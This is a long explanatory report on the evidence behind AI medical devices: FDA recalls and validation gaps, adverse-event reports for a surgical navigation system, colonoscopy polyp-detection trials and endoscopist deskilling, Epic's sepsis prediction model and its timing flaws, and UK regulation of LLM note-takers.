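Two studies have asked whether weak evidence before a device goes on sale makes a recall more likely. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found 182 recall events involving 60 of 950 AI devices. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private ones.

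Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, reached a less certain result with 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The raw figures were similar to the earlier study's, with companies recalling 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. But the gap narrowed when the researchers took other characteristics into account. For one typical kind of radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely. Devices whose documents didn't say whether a study took place had a recall hazard 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no increase.

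Hardware may explain part of the link between missing clinical studies and recalls. Ren and colleagues found that companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference. If equipment makers are also less likely to report a clinical study, some of the apparent effect of missing studies could come from faults in physical parts. It may also be that careful companies both run more studies and build better products. Neither paper can show that an extra study would have prevented a recall, although a good one would plausibly catch some faults before sale.

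Ren and colleagues also found that 12 of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, such as people not using the product as its maker expected, were recalled (39%), compared with 3.6% of the other 872. The data were limited, and a recall may itself prompt people to file reports. But the pattern fits a weakness of tests on stored scans, which involve no users.

Recalls are also a poor guide to harm outside the task definition, because companies recall products that are defective or break the rules. If a triage tool built to flag another condition delays care for a patient with a tumor but meets its accuracy target, it has worked as designed, so the delay would not be grounds for a recall.

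### What adverse-event reports can reveal

FDA also collects reports of injuries and malfunctions from manufacturers, health workers and others. In its application, mlHealth 360 cited the absence of such reports about InferRead as part of a "history of safe use". Their absence is weak evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice a problem, connect it with the software and file a report. A radiologist who opens a scan late may not know that an alert on another patient's scan caused the delay.

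A large number of reports can be just as hard to interpret. A Reuters investigation, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The company said the software identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

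The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years the device was on the market before that change. It has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, about nine times as many per year. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, and most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries.

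Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using a TruDi system when something went wrong. The company said there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused the injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits. The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and can't establish blame on their own.

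Integra is right that the reports don't prove causation. The count could also have risen because surgeons used TruDi in more operations after 2021, or because publicity about AI made them more willing to report problems. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. But this doesn't show that the AI is safe. To find out whether it is, investigators would need to compare injury rates in similar operations with and without the new features, and check the system's logs for what it displayed before each injury.

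One of the lawsuits also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify this. If the claim is true, the goal is similar to the pass mark for scan triage, but errors would matter far more. A radiologist still reads the scan when triage software misses a bleed, while a surgeon who relies on a wrong position inside a patient's head may have no time to discover the mistake.

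TruDi accounts for only a small share of the reports. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on FDA's AI list, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest may have nothing to do with AI, since many of these devices also contain ordinary equipment. Even reports that seem to concern the AI can be disputed. At least 16 concerned alleged failures of Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It blamed some of the other incidents on how data were displayed, and had told FDA that "user confusion" caused some of them. A confusing display can still lead a doctor to miss an abnormal rhythm that the algorithm classified correctly.

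### A plan to monitor devices in hospitals

FDA has begun to look for better evidence than reports and recalls provide. On 18 November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the nonprofit ECRI, said FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. ECRI wants to measure how devices perform over time and is looking for US hospitals to take part, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026). Its existing network for reporting device problems now also covers AI products and has started to receive reports about them. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no hospitals, so the plan is still at an early stage.

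The FDA may have fewer experts to act on the results. Current and former staff told Reuters about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A spokesperson for the FDA's parent department said the agency was still applying the same rigorous standards and still recruiting.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. He argued that a hospital can require a clinician to look at every image, but that a brief glance is no measure of how often reviewers catch serious errors. He urged hospitals to decide, before installing a tool, who has the authority to switch it off.

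If hospitals monitor only the sensitivity and specificity of triage software, they will repeat the test that companies already run before clearance. To detect delays to other patients, they would have to record when every scan enters the queue, when a radiologist opens it and what it turns out to show. Mastrianni and colleagues wanted data of this kind to check their simulation but could not get it, because it was technically difficult to identify every condition in a reading list and match it to the right times.

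## Polyp detection in colonoscopy

If a narrow task definition works well anywhere in medicine, it should work in polyp detection. Software that helps doctors find polyps in the bowel has one output, a box around a suspected polyp, and specialists already had an agreed score to judge it by. Researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of this software, while few AI devices cleared in the US have even one registered trial. The trials also measured how well doctors did with the software, whereas mlHealth 360 tested its head-scan product alone on stored scans.

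### How the software works and how trials score it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube back. The aim is to find and remove polyps, small growths that sometimes turn into cancer. NICE, which advises the health service in England, explains in *Information about the technologies* that computer-aided detection software highlights suspicious areas during the examination. In ASGBI's *The AI in the room*, a surgeon recalls being irritated when the software flagged a flat growth the surgeon had just passed over.

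The endoscopist looks at the boxed area and decides whether to remove anything, so a false alarm usually does little harm. A laboratory then examines the removed tissue to see whether it was an adenoma, the main precancerous type of polyp. The score therefore doesn't depend on the software's classification.

That score is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is used as a surrogate endpoint for preventing cancer because endoscopists can measure it within weeks, while cancers take years to appear. It is worth taking seriously because patients whose endoscopist has a low ADR are more likely to develop bowel cancer later, as Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*.

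In trials, the software raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (2026) combined 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. It estimated relative increases in ADR of 15% with GI Genius, 18% with CAD EYE and 26% with ENDO-AID, compared with colonoscopy without software. In an earlier analysis of 44 trials, which Bretthauer and colleagues summarise, ADR was 36.7% without software and 44.7% with it, so endoscopists found an adenoma in eight more patients out of every 100. Examinations with the software took about half a minute longer.

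The true gain in adenoma detection rate (ADR) may be smaller than reported. Endoscopists can see whether the software is on, which may affect how hard they look, and trials with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. For these reasons, the experts who reviewed the trials for guideline panels rated the evidence on ADR as low certainty.

### Small polyps and years of follow-up

ADR does not account for size, so an examination that finds a 3 mm adenoma and misses a 12 mm one counts as a success, although adenomas of 10 mm or more are the most likely to become cancer. In the 44 trials, the share of patients with an advanced growth detected rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%, while the share with a harmless (non-neoplastic) polyp detected rose from 28.8% to 34.0%.

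Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, report a trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, in settings where the adenoma detection rate was already high. With computer assistance, detection rose significantly only in an exploratory subgroup of people who had tested positive for blood in their stool. Tiny adenomas accounted for most of that increase, but they still led to more intensive follow-up under US guidelines.

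Finding a growth that would never have harmed the patient is called overdiagnosis. Nobody can identify the individual patients it affects, because the doctor removes the polyp and never learns what it would have become. Researchers therefore estimated the consequences with a computer model of people aged 60 to 69 in screening programmes. Bretthauer and colleagues report these results for every 10,000 people over ten years:

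| Outcome | Without software | With software | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

On the central estimates, about 58 more people would need follow-up for each cancer prevented, and about 318 for each death prevented. The extra follow-up is much more certain than the benefit, because the uncertainty intervals for cancers and deaths both include an increase.

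Even the central estimate of 11 fewer cancers is open to question, because the model used the relationship between ADR and later cancer that researchers had observed among endoscopists. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, argue that this relationship probably exists because ADR reflects how carefully and completely an endoscopist inspects the bowel. A careful endoscopist finds more small adenomas, but also finds more dangerous growths in areas that others skip. Software can raise ADR by pointing out tiny adenomas already on the screen, without making anyone inspect the bowel more completely. If they are right, a one-point rise in ADR from software prevents fewer cancers than one from more careful inspection, and the model overstates the benefit.

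### Why guideline panels disagreed

Three expert panels published guidance on this evidence in 2025 and reached different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software in its *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025). According to The Hospitalist (2025), the BMJ, which had collaborated on the evidence review, recommended against it shortly afterwards. In guidance written by Bretthauer and colleagues, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) weakly recommended it for screening and for monitoring people who had already had polyps. The panel passed that recommendation by 13 votes to 6.

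All three panels accepted that the software raises the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and that its effect on cancer is very uncertain. The American panel treated cancer and death as the critical outcomes and ADR as a surrogate, and judged the evidence on those critical outcomes too weak to recommend for or against the software. One of its members, Benjamin Lebwohl, was confident that the software would lead to more polyp removals and more colonoscopies but less sure how far it would reduce cancer, according to Becker's ASC's *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains*.

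The ESGE vote depended on members' judgments about what patients would want. Most members thought that a well-informed person who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept more follow-up for a small chance of avoiding cancer. The minority thought the benefit too small to justify the burden. Neither side could settle the disagreement with data. The BMJ panel had looked for relevant studies of patients' preferences about the software and found none. A higher ADR would not have settled it either, because finding more polyps increases both the hoped-for benefit and the burden.

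In England, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) allows the health service to use six products while researchers gather more evidence. NICE considered whether GI Genius had enough evidence for routine use without this condition. In its *consultation comments and responses*, NICE acknowledged that GI Genius had more evidence than its rivals, but said that most of it concerned overall ADR, which is hard to interpret. In a draft plan, NICE asks for rates of cancer after colonoscopy and for results by polyp size and type, specifically mentioning sessile serrated lesions, a precancerous type that the usual ADR leaves out.

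### When the software is switched off

The trials compared patients and assumed that endoscopists working without the software perform as well as they did before using it. A later study cast doubt on this assumption. Four Polish centres introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021 as part of the ACCEPT trial, in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared ADR on the days without the software with ADR in the three months before it was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after its introduction.

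The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before they started using the software, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms barely changed the result.

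On days with the software, the adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 25.3%. A trial that began after the software arrived would have shown a gain of 2.9 points over the 22.4% on days without it. That rate was still 3.1 points lower than the 28.4% recorded before the software arrived, although after adjustment this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit in published trials may also have come from a decline in the comparison group.

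Dependence on the software is one possible cause of the drop. An earlier experiment found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, which would fit a habit of waiting for its boxes to appear. But the centres were also much busier, performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. This was mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that fatigue or lack of time could explain the result. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

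The data can't separate these explanations. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were rushing. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. ADR fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, which could be chance. With only 19 endoscopists, a few could account for much of the result.

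It is also unclear whether the drop harmed patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the endoscopists may mainly have missed small ones. Anyone who thinks the small adenomas that software finds are unimportant should think the same of the ones doctors miss. But if unaided ADR reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel, a fall could be an early sign that doctors will miss dangerous growths too. The study was too small to rule this out, because its results are compatible with advanced adenoma detection rising or falling by about half.

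In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) described the change as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argued, people practise that part less and attend to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. The study didn't measure where endoscopists directed their attention, so it provides no evidence that they gained anything in exchange. The letter recommends tracking performance with and without the software separately and scheduling regular sessions with it off, which is sound advice whether skills were lost or reallocated. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to reach definitive conclusions.

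### Later studies of unaided skill

The best follow-up so far is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with GI Genius. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because this figure needs no laboratory result.

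The six experienced endoscopists had a rate of 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these changes was significant, and the interval for the last one excludes a decline as steep as the Polish estimate. The seven less experienced endoscopists went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, the increase with the software was significant but the remaining difference was not. Pedersen and colleagues compared these doctors with their own performance before they used the software, so a weakened comparison group can't explain the gain. But some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and the measure leaves out the smallest polyps, where a loss of vigilance might show first.

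Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days. A Japanese study weakens that explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) spent three years following a centre where half the rooms had the software and endoscopists worked both with and without it. Unaided detection didn't decline, and it improved among endoscopists who had started with high rates. But gains from three years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegian and Japanese results make lasting harm to experienced doctors look less likely, but they don't explain what happened in Poland.

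Henry and East also noticed that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it, in matched groups of 2,356 patients each. They suggest that boxes around trivial polyps might distract endoscopists from serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura responds that the numbers were small and that the groups probably differed in ways the matching missed. That seems more likely, since the cancers averaged about 20 mm across and would have been hard to overlook. The study wasn't randomised, though, so it can't exclude distraction.

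### Which harms a different trial would catch

The same trials, with the same patients, would need only a different endpoint to assess overdiagnosis. They could give equal prominence to advanced adenomas, serrated lesions, removals of harmless polyps and the number of people sent for follow-up. Hsu and colleagues reported the effect on follow-up, and it changed the meaning of their result.

Testing whether the software prevents cancer requires a much larger and longer study. If the model's central estimate is right, a trial would need about 98,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference over ten years. Counting only cancers that appear after the colonoscopy would reduce this to about 37,000 per group, but the two groups together would still include nearly twice as many people as all 48 trials combined. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a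 2026 editorial, cites the ongoing ACCEPT study as a way to find out whether better detection reduces cancer and deaths.

Even a trial of that size could miss a loss of skill if the same endoscopists treated both groups. If their unaided work got worse, more patients in the comparison group would develop cancer, which would make the software look better. To detect this, researchers have to study the doctors as well as the patients, for example by randomising endoscopists or whole centres to use the software or not, and recording everyone's unaided performance beforehand.

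Hospitals could make a similar comparison with their own staff, but they would need a lot of data. Even if an endoscopist's true ADR stays at 25%, the rates from two sets of 100 examinations can differ by 12 points through chance alone, twice the drop in the Polish study. A hospital would therefore have to combine results from many endoscopists or keep scheduling sessions without the software until a trend is visible.

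## A hospital sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection gets out of control and damages its own organs. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) points out that nobody has validated a standard test for it. Doctors have no test that can confirm sepsis the way a laboratory can confirm that a polyp removed during a colonoscopy was an adenoma, so anyone who builds a sepsis alert has to decide what counts as a case and when it began.

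Hospitals have good reason to want a sepsis alert, because sepsis can be fatal and its early signs, such as a fast pulse or shortness of breath, have many other causes. *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) reports that more than 1.7 million Americans develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 adults die of it in hospital or leave for hospice care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

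### How Epic defined a case

Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside the electronic records software that the company sells to many US hospitals. The original version is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the company had settled on 50 inputs, including vital signs, lab results, past hospital visits and medication orders. The score updates every 15 to 20 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

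To train the model, Epic counted patients as cases if the hospital had billed for sepsis. It set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Like the cost records in the care-management case, billing codes were attractive because hospitals already kept them.

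Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for Epic, tested the model at five Colorado hospitals. They also used billing codes to determine which patients had sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But the model's score typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, a blood test doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The model didn't run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

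### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a diagnostic code plus two signs of inflammation throughout the body and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

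The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was 0.63. Tech Brew (2021) misreported this as the model being "only correct 63% of the time". At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). The model did better than chance, since it caught 33% of cases, while alerts for a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18%.

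Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics on time, so the alert could have sped up treatment for at most 7% of all patients with sepsis. The model flagged about 38 patients for each of those 183.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement to Jercich, reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. It also couldn't have raised the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

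Epic made a stronger argument when it said that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients in real use. Whether identifying them is worth 38 alerts per patient depends on how much work each alert causes and how much sooner treatment would start, and the study measured neither. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently.

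### Alerts that follow the doctor

The difference in onset matters because a model can score well by detecting treatment already under way. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a lactate test, a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:15 the model recalculates the patient's score, which now includes the antibiotic order, and raises an alert. At 11:00 the lab results show organ dysfunction and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who uses 11:00 as the onset will credit the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor acted 15 minutes before the alert.

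If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably won't bill for it, and the training data, which relies on billing codes, will list that patient as not having sepsis. Training then penalises the model for giving high scores to these patients, who would gain most from an alert.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much timing affected the score. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. They then calculated the model's accuracy with three cutoffs.

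| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest cutoff, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of all stays involved sepsis, so a hospital picking patients at random would have been right about as often.

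The model's use of doctors' decisions explains only part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder, partly because the record contains less information. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that the harder task caused more than half of the drop in Epic's model. Each patient's result was their highest score before a cutoff, and the cutoff came early for patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis may therefore have had more time to reach a high score, which could help explain an AUC below 0.5.

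Even so, the result undermines the main reason to install the alert. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release that some of the model's data probably reflected clinicians' suspicions, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

### What changed in the revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that the company began recommending training the model on each hospital's own data and adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. That definition, Sepsis-3, requires organ dysfunction along with a suspected infection. The new version also uses a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees.

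In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version performed better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

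Some of the apparent gain since 2021 comes from testing the model on different patients. The Michigan study covered hospitalized patients, while the new studies include everyone who visits an emergency department, many of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 for all 198,494 visits, 68% of which ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Among patients who were admitted, the AUC was only 0.75.

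In the same study, both the number of sepsis cases and the model's AUC depended on how sepsis was defined. There were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the CDC's surveillance definition, and 2,366 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. With the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

The Sepsis-3 label also depends partly on clinicians' decisions. It counts an infection as suspected only if the patient had a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated still count as healthy. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order both, which helps the patient meet the definition and makes the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version arrived. Dutta and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores. Under Sepsis-3, they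 found no drop in AUC when they excluded scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics, but the AUC fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores that followed the first lactate order.

An alert that comes before the Sepsis-3 onset may still come after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In the Mass General Brigham study, the typical alert gave 3.4 hours of warning at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms. The comparison is only rough, because the clinicians may have found sepsis easier to spot in a written vignette than on a busy ward.

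Epic reported that in August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reported that a 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and cited the new results from four health systems.

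### Evidence on deaths

Even an accurate alert may not help patients, because staff have to respond and the treatment has to work. The best-known study of deaths concerns a different system, TREWS, which came out of Johns Hopkins and is now sold by Bayesian Health. The study covered 764,707 visits to five hospitals, including 17,538 with sepsis. Patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on the alert in time, according to the company's announcement in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

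That comparison is between patients who got a prompt response and patients who didn't, all in hospitals with the alert. It shows that clinicians used the system and that prompt responses were associated with fewer deaths, which no accuracy test could show. But it doesn't show how many patients would have died without the alert. Staff may respond faster on quieter wards, or to patients with more obvious infections, and those patients might have done better anyway. Researchers can adjust only for differences that appear in the records.

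Comparing death rates before and after a hospital installs an alert has a different weakness, because staff may record more mild cases of sepsis once the alert is in use. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study of Epic's model. The study found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis afterwards, but it identified patients by billing codes, which depend on what staff record. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis cases a year and 20 of those patients die. After an alert makes staff more watchful, they record another 30 mild cases, one of which ends in death. The death rate falls from 20% to 16% without the alert saving anyone.

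A randomised trial avoids both problems. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to usual care or to care in which staff also saw Epic's original alert. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, according to Barey, and MetroHealth reported that they had more days "alive and out of hospital". The trial took place in one health system and ended early because the results were good, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model didn't lead to earlier antibiotics.

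The MetroHealth result is still the best evidence in Epic's favour. It doesn't contradict the poor accuracy figures, because a mediocre alert may help if a team is ready to check each patient quickly. MetroHealth had pharmacists and doctors respond to the alert together, and Barey credited the combination of "people, process and technology". The trial can't separate the model's share of the benefit from the team's.

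### Alert fatigue, local differences and the lack of review

Where no team is ready to respond, false alarms can make the alert useless. One clinician told MedCity News (2021) that warnings appeared two or three times a day, including for a patient whose lung disease explained the symptoms, and that nurses worried they were failing their patients. Doctors eventually ignored the alerts or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory*. AUC doesn't measure this, because it stays the same whether staff read every alert or none.

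Hospitals without Epic's model often use cruder scores that may interrupt staff even more. Barey said that Epic's model alerted for 27% fewer patients than one common method. Even with the revised version, Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the total but didn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

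The number of alerts can also change when the patient population changes. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from the original model jumped at 24 hospitals at the start of the pandemic, even though there were fewer patients. The original model was also less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

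With the revised version, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores in that situation. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

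Each hospital had to discover such things for itself, because Epic released the original model without FDA review. US law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules, and continuous sepsis monitors had historically stayed outside the FDA's oversight. In May 2026, Bayesian Health's system became the first to receive 510(k) clearance.

Earlier FDA review might not have exposed the timing problem. If the agency had accepted billing codes as the standard for who had sepsis, Epic could have submitted its AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which looks respectable. To find the flaw, reviewers would have had to ask how accurate the scores were before clinicians acted.

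## Note-taking and wellness tools at the edge of medical device law

Epic released its original sepsis model without FDA review. Yet software that detects sepsis from patients' records and alerts staff counts as a medical device under FDA's 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Other health products are harder to classify, and their makers can sometimes avoid the device rules, or qualify for a lower risk class, by changing how they describe the product.

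The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on this problem on 5 February 2026 as part of the AI Airlock, a programme for testing ways to regulate AI medical devices. Companies, clinicians, regulators, academics and patient representatives discussed two products that use large language models: a note-taker for doctors and a health coach for the public. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* summarises their views and is not MHRA policy.

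Under UK law, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating a disease. That purpose also determines the product's risk class, from I to III, and how much evidence the manufacturer needs.

### How one new function changes a product's status

TORTUS transcribes a consultation, picks out the clinically relevant information and drafts notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest class. Workshop participants tried to identify when it would move from documenting care to supporting clinical decisions, a change that would probably put it in a higher class.

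When a patient mentions heavy periods and constant tiredness, TORTUS can record both in the notes. If it also suggested a test for iron deficiency, it would be supporting a clinical decision, even with the same language model and the same consultation.

The software can affect decisions even without that function. It has to choose which parts of a conversation are relevant, and a doctor who later reads notes that omit the tiredness is less likely to think of iron deficiency. Participants said that current rules don't specifically address this kind of indirect influence. They also warned that errors could have more severe consequences as TORTUS becomes more closely connected to patients' health records.

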